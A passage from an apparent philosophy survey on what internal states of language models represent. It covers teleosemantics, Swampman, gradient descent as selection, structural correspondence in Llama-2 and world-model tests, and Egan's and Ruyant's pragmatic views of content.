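| Martínez | Fly | Error | Error | Error |

### Indeterminate functions

Fodor thought the disagreement over what the frog represents showed that selection cannot fix content. If the flies in the pond are exactly the small, dark, moving things there, then snapping at flies is as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and nothing in the frog's history favours either description.

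The problem remains even when the properties do not always occur together, because selection favours chains of effects. Neander's example is a change in the shape of haemoglobin that let some antelopes take up more oxygen. They could then graze on higher ground, where they ate better, resisted disease and had more young. The change spread because of all these effects, so each could count as its function.

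One reply is to pick out the effect that belongs to the part itself. Oxygen can fail to circulate because of the lungs, so Papineau takes the heart's specific function to be pumping, the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. Neander narrows the possible contents by looking at which causes the state is sensitive to. The two rules give definite but different answers for the same frog with the same history. Selection seems to narrow the possible contents to a few, and the theorist chooses among them by adopting a rule. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, accept that the contents of simple creatures' states are indeterminate.

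### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles in a swamp produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends cannot tell the difference. But no part of Swampman has a history of selection, so most teleosemantic theories imply that his brain states have no functions and that he has no thoughts about anything, which many people find absurd.

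The analogous case for language models is a random number generator that happens to print every weight in Gemma-2-2B. An ordinary copy of Gemma is different because its weights come from Gemma's training. The randomly generated model would give the same answers as Gemma, its direction 8575 would be active on the same texts, and every probe and intervention would give the same results. But according to a historical theory, only the trained model could have a state about horses.

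Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition about Swampman is mistaken. Before chemists discovered that water is H2O, people could imagine water made of something else, but it wasn't possible. If having thoughts depends on history, a Swampman with thoughts is impossible in the same way. Papineau's weaker reply is that teleosemantics describes what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Bence Nanay avoids the problem by defining function without reference to history. On his theory, a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it.

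*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that, on Shea's account, Swampman's states can come to represent things once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and settles into stable patterns of success and failure. A language model whose weights no longer change does not learn in this way, so the randomly printed Gemma might acquire content only if somebody trained it further.

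Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, defends a broader version of teleosemantics in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, in which a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect. Gradient descent optimised the language model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people, but he sees no need to write evolution into the theory. This version supplies the direction that mutual information lacks, because training adjusted Gemma's horse feature to fit the text and not the other way round.

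Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if a past process optimised it. It is structurally optimised if the hypothesis that it serves a purpose predicts a lot about it, whatever its past. Swampman's thoughts are optimised only structurally. The same is true of "1+1=2" if drifting gas particles happen to spell it in space, so anyone who says Swampman has thoughts may have to accept that the gas means something too. Demski regards this as more a matter of choice than of discovery.

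Structural optimisation would suit interpretability researchers, who usually have the finished network and little of its history. But it may bring back the disjunction problem. The hypothesis that the image feature serves to detect "horses or cows at night" predicts its activity better than the hypothesis that it serves to detect horses. To favour the second hypothesis, one would have to give weight to simplicity or to what the later layers do with the feature.

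### A target without a content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept most of the biology but deny that it yields content. On their view, evolution explains why the frog's state targets flies, but the state's function is to guide the tongue, not to represent that things are a certain way. They hold that content must be able to be true or false and must present its object under some guise, as when someone thinks of the same horse as last year's winner and as the animal in the far field. They think only creatures with social practices have states like that.

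Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that the objection treats content as correlation plus function. They concede that Dretske and Neander may be open to it, because a state whose job is to correlate with flies still only correlates with them. Millikan's theory instead uses what Mann and Pain call a mapping relation. The consumer's response determines which state of affairs a signal is supposed to match, and the producer is supposed to send the signal when that state of affairs holds. This gives each signal a truth condition. If the frog snaps at a shadow, the signal is false, which explains why the frog goes hungry. Unlike a correlation, a signal can also be true by accident, as when the visual system misfires just as a fly passes.

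Mann and Pain reject the requirement of a guise because they think Millikan can explain the puzzles about identity that motivate it without assuming guises. They also suspect that the dispute is partly verbal, since both sides describe the same mechanisms in the frog and agree that the frog can get things wrong.

John Haugeland describes a harder case. A species of bird has evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous butterflies in its habitat are yellow. Its yellow detector also responds to an unusual pattern of red and green stripes on butterflies that are safe to eat. Every bird of the species responds this way, so Haugeland argues that we have no basis for saying that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow. Mann and Pain answer that the extra commitments he requires for objective truth might themselves depend on functions. Papineau's point about false alarms seems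 to be a more direct reply. Avoiding striped butterflies deprived the birds of food and did nothing to preserve the detector. But on this reply the birds are mistaken about poison, and Haugeland could still say that they make no mistake about yellow.

If Mann and Pain are right, a probe is poor evidence of content because it establishes a correlation without showing that any consumer uses the state. Interventions are better evidence because they show that later layers respond to the feature, but they don't show that training shaped the feature and the later layers to work together.

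### Whether gradient descent selects

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. At each step, the training program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a number that is higher the worse the predictions are. It then calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Goldstein and Levinstein call training a form of artificial selection, and hold that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in minimising the loss.

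Neander's 1991 definition refers to ancestors, genotypes and inclusive fitness. A network has none of these, because it is a single system that changes and not a population that reproduces. But other teleosemantic theories do not require a population. Papineau counts individual learning as a source of functions, and Dretske counted conditioning. Justin Garson argues that a process can give things functions if it retains some and loses others because of what they do, even if nothing is copied.

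Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, shows how much a single changing system can achieve, using a lottery that Neander herself described. The aim is to match seven numbers, each between 1 and 30. Write *L* for the length of the sequence and *p* for the chance of guessing one number. The expected number of draws is

$$\frac{1}{p^L} = 30^7 \approx 22 \text{ billion} \qquad \text{or at most about} \qquad \frac{L}{p} = 7 \times 30 = 210$$

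The larger figure assumes the player draws all seven numbers again each time, while the smaller one assumes the player keeps each correct number once it appears. A player who can erase and replace the wrong numbers needs only one ticket. Arthur concludes that adaptation needs variation, differences in how long variants last, and enough memory for gains to accumulate, but it does not need reproduction. The paper's examples include neural networks.

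The fit isn't perfect, because Arthur requires random variation, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to move. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) finds the randomness in the initial weights, which contain many random patterns. Training amplifies the useful ones and diminishes the rest. Unlike evolution, training does not keep producing new variation on top of what it has built.

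This difference matters less for content than it might for biology. Teleosemantics uses selection to establish that a part is there because of what it did. In a population, animals with weaker hearts die, and their deaths affect which hearts later generations have. Gradient descent instead calculates how slightly different versions of the network would have performed, without creating those versions. The weights still end up as they are because of their effect on the loss.

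Shea's account fits training best, since it explicitly includes learning from feedback. Training a language model stabilises good prediction of the next token, so it is unclear whether any function that training confers concerns the world or only text. Functions might also come from designers' intentions. A talk at Umeå University considered the role of these intentions while applying teleosemantics to Word2Vec, an early method for turning words into lists of numbers.

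*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different worry, that teleosemantics explains what a state means within a system that already uses its states in an organised way, and so assumes the organisation it might have been expected to explain. At the start of training, a network's earlier and later layers are all random, and nothing uses a horse feature as a sign of horses. The layers that produce the feature and the layers that use it have to develop together, so there may be no definite step at which the feature begins to mean anything.

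### From the model to a single feature

Even if training gives a whole model the function of predicting text, it doesn't follow that each feature has a function. A feature might be a by-product of other useful changes, or it might have developed for one purpose and later begun to serve another. Researchers can delete a feature and measure how much the loss rises, but this shows what the feature contributes now, not why it exists. Goldstein and Levinstein's phrase "role in minimising loss" could refer to either.

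A feature was selected for tracking horses only if it was active on horses during training, this activity lowered the loss through its effect on later layers, and training built or kept the weights that produce the feature because the activity lowered the loss.

The mathematics of training makes the last condition fairly precise. Let *ℓ* be the loss on one example, *s* the strength of the feature on it, and *w* a weight in an earlier layer. The effect of *w* on the loss divides into two parts:

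$$\frac{d\ell}{dw} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial w} + \text{effects of } w \text{ that bypass the feature}$$

In the product, ∂*ℓ*/∂*s* is negative if more activity in the feature would have improved the prediction on that example, and ∂*s*/∂*w* measures how much the weight affects the activity. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) describes training as selecting features by strengthening the paths that lead to them. If the product accounts for most of the changes in the relevant weights, training built the feature for its own effects. If effects that bypass the feature account for most of them, the feature is more like the thump, a side effect.

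The sign of ∂*ℓ*/∂*s* also bears on the disjunction problem. Suppose the image model learned to name animals from a training set with 500 horses and 20 cows at night. On an average horse, slightly more activity in the feature lowers the loss at a rate of 0.2. On an average cow at night it raises the loss at a rate of 0.3, because it makes the model more likely to answer "horse". If the weights affect the feature equally on all 520 images, the push towards more activity is

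$$500 \times 0.2 - 20 \times 0.3 = 100 - 6 = 94$$

The feature survives and still responds to cows at night, although each of those cows counted against it. It exists because of the horses, so its content is "horse" and its responses to cows are mistakes. At these rates, the same would be true with 300 such cows, since they would count only 90 against the feature and the horses count 100 in its favor.

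Suppose a second model learned to report any large animal to a farmer, and its feature was active on exactly the same images as the first model's. In the second model, activity on the cows would have lowered the loss, so the cows would be part of the reason the feature exists. The two features would therefore differ in content even though they behave identically.

This example relies on labels that people supplied, so some of the content may derive from their intentions. The content is also partly indeterminate, because if every horse in the training set had a mane and nothing else did, the calculation would be the same for "horse" as for "animal with a mane".

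### Evidence from training

A sparse autoencoder complicates the search for a feature's history because it has its own training history. Entry 8575 exists because it helped the autoencoder reconstruct Gemma's activations. To learn what the corresponding direction in Gemma is for, researchers would have to track activity along that direction across copies of Gemma saved during Gemma's training.

Several experiments could then test for selection. Researchers could check whether the feature came to track horses as later layers came to rely on it. They could compute ∂*ℓ*/∂*s* on the training passages at each saved copy of the model, and see whether passages about horses contributed most of the gradient. They could also retrain the model while preventing the loss from affecting earlier weights through the feature. If the feature still tracked horses just as well, its usefulness would not have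 produced the tracking. Retraining without horses would also help here, although it was no use for testing Fodor's theory. Few outsiders could do any of this with a commercial model, since developers seldom publish the training data or the intermediate copies.

Researchers have begun to study the histories of individual features. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) followed features through training and found that a core population, or "scaffold", appears to be largely settled in the first 1% of training. The rest of training seems mostly to adjust the directions of features whose roles are already fixed. The paper suggests that the early stage favours features that are active in many contexts, because they receive more of the training signal and are less likely to stop activating. If so, a feature can survive because it is active often, whatever it tracks. Gemma's horse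 feature is rarely active, and evidence that it is for tracking horses would more likely come from what the later adjustments improved than from its survival.

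## Structural theories: content as shared structure

Structural theories base content at least partly on how relations within a whole set of states mirror relations among things. On a road map of northern England, for example, a dot stands for York partly because of its place among the other dots. It is closer to the Leeds dot than to the Manchester dot, just as York is closer to Leeds than to Manchester. Informational and teleosemantic theories, by contrast, can assign content to a single feature by itself.

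Philosophers call this mirroring a structural correspondence. Let *R* be a relation among internal states and *S* a relation among things. A structural correspondence is a mapping *f* that assigns a thing to each state so that, for any two states *a* and *b*,

$$R(a,b) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad S(f(a),f(b))$$

Real correspondences are usually partial, so they come in degrees. *R* and *S* can also be different relations. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells, brain cells that are each most active when a rat is in a particular location. Cells for adjacent places excite each other strongly, so connection strength corresponds to closeness in space. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

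Structural theories seem to allow a representation to be wrong, but correspondence alone can't explain how. If a printer swaps the dots for York and Leeds, the result is still a map of northern England, but it puts both in the wrong place. The misprinted map might match some other region better, and if a map were about whatever it matched best, this one would be an accurate map of that region.

The view is especially attractive for models that learn only from text. In 2020, Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It has never encountered a coconut, so it seems unable to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Williams notes that the example is strongest if content can come only from causal or informational links to things. A structural correspondence doesn't require such links. Texts tend to mention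 neighbouring cities together, so a model that learned these patterns might arrange its states for cities much as the cities are arranged. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found a similar correspondence for colour. In three language models, words for similar colours produced similar activations, and the match with a standard three-dimensional colour space was modest but statistically significant.

### A map in Llama-2

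Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran each place name through the models and recorded the activation at its last token. They then trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can find only positions that vary along straight directions. They used the same method for dates. The results below are for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, on names not used to train the probe. An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

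| Names | Property predicted | Number of names | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Latitude and longitude | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | Latitude and longitude | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | Publication date | 28,389 | 0.746 |

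More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better, which suggests that the straight directions capture most of what a probe can recover.

For a structural theory, it matters whether the map is in the model or only in the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might have a separate feature for each country but no geography. The probe could then learn from its training data where each country is and place every city at the centre of its country. To test this, they trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to locate places there. The error for each place was the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than the place itself, so random guessing would score 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong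 coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own arrangement of places, which the probe must learn to convert into latitude and longitude. Such an arrangement would be enough for a structural theory, because a map can preserve relations among places without using human coordinates. But they could not rule out that the model instead has a hierarchy of features for regions that cross national borders.

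"Language Models Represent Space and Time" also reports single neurons that track location or date. Fixing a date neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. Switching off a location neuron did the most damage to predictions in passages about climate, especially of codes such as "Aw" for tropical savanna. The location neuron therefore affects the output, but it may do so because it tracks climate rather than location.

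*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later revised the picture of the vehicle. It reused the data on release dates and American places with the smallest Llama-2 model. It probed for many functions of a date or position, not only the date or position itself, and recovered curved shapes in activation space. If dates lie along a curve, the order of the years is preserved along it, but the straight-line distance between two activations need not be proportional to the years between them. So researchers may agree that a correspondence exists but disagree about which relation it preserves.

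### Good predictions from the wrong structure

Identifying each state with a probe doesn't show that the states fit together. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the usual architecture for language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks around the same 4,580 intersections. Each model's top-rated turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. A linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time in the shortest-route model and 99% in the random-walk model.

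Predicting legal next moves is weak evidence that a model has an internal map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. In more than 99% of positions no column is full, so even a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move.

Their own tests examine longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 on this test and the random-walk model 0.50, where the true map scores 1. If two routes lead to different places, some continuations are possible from only one of them, and the model should allow those only after the route that leads there. The shortest-route model identified only 20% of these continuations,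 whereas the random-walk model identified nearly all of them.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's directions. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Adding random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors do not explain the model's map. The failures had practical effects too. When they replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 66%. Replacing 10% of turns lowered the share to 6%.

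In these models, a state can carry information about a location even though the states do not fit together as the streets do. On an informational theory, each state might count as representing an intersection, but a structural theory would give much less reason to call the whole set a map of Manhattan. However, the tests examine only the directions the model outputs, and a good internal map that later layers use badly could lead to the same failures.

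Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead asked what a model learns easily. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions of position had an *R*² above 0.9999, then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force depend on the two masses and the distance between them:

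$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

If the model had organised the orbits by these quantities, the law should have been easy for it to learn. Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted the model's force predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities as input recovered Newton's law every time.

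When Vafa and colleagues applied their method to models trained on Othello games, the models tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal. The models seem to mirror a structure that is coarser than the board but sufficient for their training task.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the model received positions. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the model had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the codes with an *R*² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues then gave new models continuous coordinates and varied how much of the orbit they could see. A probe recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from a model that saw 100 past positions (*R*² of about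 0.998), and the gravitational force from one that saw only two (*R*² of about 0.999).

Liu and colleagues call the first kind of model Keplerian, because it fits an ellipse to the past and continues it, and the second Newtonian. The orbits contain both structures, and the Keplerian model predicted them more accurately, so successful prediction does not show which structure a model has learned. A fairly good probe does not show this either, since force could be decoded from the Keplerian model with an *R*² of about 0.9. Liu and colleagues used probes to tell the two models apart and did not intervene on the activations, so their claim that one computes forces and the other fits ellipses is an inference.

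### Newman's objection and the symmetry objection

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman argued that having the right structure may be trivial, which challenges an assumption behind the experiments, that it is significant. Bertrand Russell had suggested that perception tells us only about the structure of the external world. Newman replied that if any relation counts, we learn almost nothing from the claim that the world has a certain structure, beyond how many things it contains.

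The proof is short. Take five activations for cities, which a direction in Llama-2 orders from south to north, and five biscuits in a tin. Pair them off in any way, using *f* for the pairing. Then define a relation *S* among the biscuits by listing the pairs for which it holds:

$$S = \{(f(a),f(b)) : R(a,b)\}$$

Suppose a relation *R* holds among five activations, and a mapping *f* pairs each activation with one of five biscuits. If we define *S* to hold between two biscuits exactly when *R* holds between their activations, *f* is a structural correspondence. The same is true of all 120 possible pairings. If structural correspondence were enough for content, the activations would be about the biscuits, and about any other five things too.

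An obvious response to Newman's objection is to allow only natural relations, such as distance, and exclude those invented for the purpose. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they limit themselves to linear probes, but this does not always rule out trivial matches. An activation in the largest Llama-2 model has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe has 8,192 weights for each coordinate and could usually fit up to 8,192 places exactly, even if their coordinates had been shuffled at random. Gurnee and Tegmark avoided this problem by using many more places and testing the probe on places it had not been trained on. The correspondence they found is therefore not trivial in Newman's sense, but it may not be the only nontrivial one, because the activations may match patterns in the text about cities just as well.

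Structural correspondence also has the symmetry problem that Goodman raised about portraits. If *f* pairs each state with a different thing, its inverse pairs the things with the states equally well. So if correspondence were enough for representation, geography would represent Llama-2's activations as much as the activations represent geography.

### Correspondences that a system exploits

Because of these objections, few philosophers hold that a structural correspondence is enough for representation. The usual reply is that the system must also exploit the correspondence, using it in a way that explains the system's success at some task. This gives the relation a direction. A map represents northern England, rather than the reverse, because travellers use the map to get around the region and do better when the map is accurate.

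Williams, drawing on Shea, divides exploitation into two conditions. First, the system's processing must be causally sensitive to the relation among its internal states. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to mirror something in the world, but they fail this condition because nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the internal relation matches the external one. Distances between states in a frog's brain could by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses those distances, the asteroids do not help explain how it catches flies, so this match fails the second condition, as the biscuits do.

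Some evidence suggests that language models meet the sensitivity condition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how models answer questions about capital cities. In certain layers, the network adds a particular list of numbers to the activation, and its answer changes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added this list in other contexts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams suggests, somewhat speculatively, that such models may work out the step from "France" to "Paris" and apply the same step to "Poland". If so, relations among the activations affect the output. But sensitivity to one kind of step does not show sensitivity to distance in activation space generally, so researchers would have to check each proposed correspondence separately.

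It is harder to show that a model's success depends on a match with the world. The arrangement of its internal states for countries and cities might match real capitals only because it matches which names occur together in text, and the match with text might fully explain the model's success. Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two explanations. Sydney probably appears with "Australia" more often than Canberra does, and Lagos with "Nigeria" more often than Abuja does. Researchers could shift the activations towards the real pattern of capitals in one trial and towards the pattern in text in another, and see which shift improves performance more.

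The result depends on what counts as good performance, and Williams argues that training determines this. If training has rewarded a model only for predicting text, a probable answer is a success even when it is false. If people have also rewarded it for honest answers, truth matters too. Either kind of model could in principle exploit a correspondence with the world, because information about the real capitals might help it predict what people write.

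In the closest existing experiment, reported in *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes for the coordinates of cities on two older language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. As Williams describes it, they then pushed the activations away from the values that the probe associated with a city's true position, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards those values helped only slightly. This is evidence that the models use something in the geographical arrangement, but Chen and colleagues did not test a rival arrangement based on text. They also scored the answers for truth, although both models had been trained only to predict text.

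Williams seems right that correspondences could give a model's states content about the world if the model exploits them, but not otherwise. This condition makes the structural theory less distinctive, however. Training history determines what counts as success, so the theory needs something like the functions of teleosemantics. Structure still matters because it explains how a model could respond correctly to a pair of cities it has never seen together.

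### Whether large models converge on one picture

Two printings of a map of northern England match each other better than either matches the region, but neither printing is about the other. Similarly, two neural networks can have similar activations without either network's activations being about the other's. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues reported that as models become larger and more capable, their activations become more alike, even when one model processes images and the other text. They proposed that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

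One of their measures uses nearest neighbours. Give model *A* a set of *m* images and model *B* the captions. For each image, list the *k* other images whose activations are closest to its own in *A*, and do the same for its caption in *B*. If *N*ᴬ(*i*) and *N*ᴮ(*i*) are the two lists for pair *i*, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |N^A(i) \cap N^B(i)|$$

This is 1 if every input has the same neighbours in each model. Other measures are global and compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs.

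Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size alone can raise such scores. On a common global measure, the score expected by chance grows with the length of the activations relative to the number of inputs. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its expected value for unrelated models is *k*/(*m* − 1) whatever their size. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. Two 12-layer models offer 144 comparisons, while two 80-layer models offer 6,400.

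Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer belonged to their images, and repeating the whole procedure many times. This gives a threshold *c* that scores seldom exceed by chance. If the observed score *s* is above *c*, and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

$$\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.24 with a threshold of 0.15, and a pair of large models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25. The raw score rises with size, but the corrected score falls from about 0.11 to 0.07. In the real data, global convergence largely disappeared after correction. Models still matched on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

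The correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the search for the best pair of layers can cause it to remove a global trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, in the middle or at the end of the models, the corrected global score still trended in the same direction with language-model size. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. They also examined a finding by Koepke and colleagues (2026) that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs. This is partly because an input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set, so the test measures agreement on finer distinctions, which models can lack even when they agree on coarser ones.

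Even perfect agreement between models would not establish what they represent. Landau and Keren argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that measures of alignment inherit the disjunction problem, because they compare patterns of similarity and cannot distinguish a correct representation from a shared error. If two image models both group cows at night with horses, that shared confusion raises their alignment score. The models may also agree because they learned from similar data. Landau and Keren accept that convergence may show that different models organise information in similar and useful ways, but they argue that to support a claim about reality, researchers would have to find out what the shared structure does in each model and how it contributes to success or failure at particular tasks.

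## Pragmatic theories: content from explanation and human use

How much a state contributes to a model's success depends on what counts as success. In most teleosemantic theories, and in the structural theory that Williams favours, the system's history determines this. On pragmatic theories, people determine it, and they supply the state's content when they explain the network or use it. On these theories, someone could know every weight and activation in Gemma, and every step of its training, without finding a fact inside the network that settles what the horse feature is about.

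### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, combines realism about vehicles with a pragmatic view of content. She begins with a machine that adds. One mapping, *f*ᴿ, groups the machine's physical states into symbols such as numerals, and another, *f*ᴵ, assigns a number to each symbol. Suppose that states *p*₁ and *p*₂ together cause the machine to enter state *p*₃. The machine adds if, in every such case,

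$$f^I(f^R(p_3)) = f^I(f^R(p_1)) + f^I(f^R(p_2))$$

The same causes have the same effects whether or not anyone reads the symbols as numbers. Calling the process addition is useful because it summarises many causal facts in one word.

Egan treats the science of vision in the same way. The theory covers the mathematical function that the visual system computes, the steps and structures involved, and whatever reliably correlates with those structures in the normal environment. She holds that these facts are enough to explain why the system succeeds and why it occasionally fails. A scientist who adds that some state represents an edge is giving a gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics to the ability the theory is meant to explain. A gloss can also be a placeholder in an unfinished theory. Many of Neuronpedia's labels seem to be such placeholders, since nobody has yet worked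 out what later layers do with most of the features.

A gloss still has to fit the facts. In Egan's example, a scientist can interpret a system's states as stock index prices only if the states track the market, which is very unlikely without a causal connection. The scientist must also explain how the system uses the states. Usually several contents meet both conditions, and the choice among them depends on the purpose of the explanation. On Egan's view, the rival readings of the frog's state can each be right for a different question. "Fly" may be best for explaining the frog's place in its environment, and "small, dark, moving thing" for explaining how its visual system works.

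In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, which summarizes her 2025 book, Egan concludes that the same state could have had a different content or none, and that it is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss. For example, the image model has a feature that is active on horses and on cows at night. Researchers who want to know why the model calls some cows horses would label the feature "horse" and count the cows as mistakes. If they instead wanted to know how the model builds the feature from detectors for simpler shapes, they might label it "long head on four legs", and the cows would not be mistakes.

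Egan writes about brains, but her view carries over easily to networks. Coelho Mollo (2026) points out in *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* that interpretability researchers took many of their methods from cognitive science.

A commenter on Egan's blog post objected that interpretation comes in much earlier than she allows. The commenter argued that scientists are already interpreting something when they call it a prey-catching mechanism, and that they use this description to decide which correlations matter. Egan replied that scientists do describe the ability in terms of aboutness, but that this doesn't mean their explanation of it has to use those terms. Her reply seems easier to accept when the explanation is of a language model rather than a person, because when researchers ask how Gemma answers questions about horses, the meanings of the questions can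 come from the people who read them.

### What a label has to earn

In *What are representations for?*, Rosa Cao (2022) distinguishes four things called representations: a person's own thoughts; patterns of neural activity that vary with something of interest; anything whose role is to stand for something or carry information for a user; and schemes that map a whole class of contents onto physical states. In a podcast discussion published by The Transmitter (2025), she was happy for scientists to use the word for things that have little to do with mental representations, but she objected to conflating the two uses and pretending to have an explanation. Edouard Machery, another philosopher in the discussion, thought that neuroscientists do distinguish the two uses.

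Researchers can check whether a label explains anything by seeing what it lets them predict and control. If "horses" is a good label for Gemma's feature, they should be able to predict that the feature will be active on a veterinary textbook they have never tried, and that suppressing it will make the model worse at continuing the book. They could not predict this from a list of the texts that have activated the feature so far. If the feature turned out to respond only to spelling, the predictions would fail and they would have to change the label.

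But passing this test may not require aboutness. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* reports an argument by John Krakauer and William Ramsey that neuroscientists can get equally good predictions by calling a state a causal mediator rather than a representation. Gemma's feature would then be only a causal step between horse passages and horse words. Krakauer and Ramsey want stronger evidence before anyone calls a state a representation, such as evidence of how later computations use it. Jacqueline Harding's criteria for language models also require evidence of use.

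A pragmatist can agree that the causal explanation is complete and still keep the label because it is convenient. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond similarly recommends studying what talk of representation enables scientists to do, without first deciding what representation is.

### Derived content

An older argument reaches a similar conclusion about machines but not about people. In 1980, John Searle imagined someone in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. The answers mean something to the people outside, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program is in the same position, and that its symbols have only derived content, which depends on outside interpreters and social conventions.

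Searle thought that human thoughts have content of their own, so brains have something that computers lack. But Egan treats content as a gloss in brains too. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo reject Searle's conclusion about machines, arguing that language models have intrinsic as well as derived content and can have it without a body or senses.

If a language model's content is derived, it matters whose interpretation counts. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, approaches this question through theories of scientific models, which also cover maps. Ruyant thinks that what a map represents depends on norms of appropriate use, which can come from its makers, from institutions or from established practice. Someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon is therefore misusing a map of Lisbon. If users decided what a map represents,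 it would instead be a very inaccurate map of Brussels.

Ruyant applies this to a language model as a whole and concludes that it represents a class of appropriate text. Its makers define the class when they filter the training data and fine-tune the model. Someone who talks to a chatbot is therefore using it to imagine how a conversation would go, and someone who takes its output as a direct description of the world is misusing it. Ruyant gives three reasons:

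- Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and these pieces do not stand for parts of anything in the world.
- Developers train the models on text, without direct data about the world.
- The makers call them models of language.

None of these reasons seems decisive. The letters in "horse" do not stand for parts of a horse either, but the word still refers to horses. Also, if makers and established practice set the norms, a company that sells a chatbot for answering factual questions seems to have made that an appropriate use. Ruyant answers that vendors may be encouraging misuse. The theory then needs a way to distinguish widespread misuse from a new norm.

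In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval doubts that scientists are representing anything scientifically when they apply a general-purpose neural network with little theory built into its design. Theories that do not require a model to be similar to its target accommodate such networks better, but Kieval thinks these theories risk trivialising the idea of using a model to reason about something else.

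### Deployment functions

Norms for using chatbots don't cover individual internal directions, such as direction 8575. Iwan Williams has proposed a three-step way to get from a system's purpose to the content of its parts, in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk on the July 2026 programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP, 2026). Etiological functions are those that come from a system's history, such as its training.

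1. An AI system has the deployment function of doing *G* if people design, deploy or use it to do *G*.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing *F* if it contributes to the system's doing *G* by doing *F*.
3. If *F* is carrying information about *P*, the component represents *P*, and it misrepresents when it fails to carry that information.

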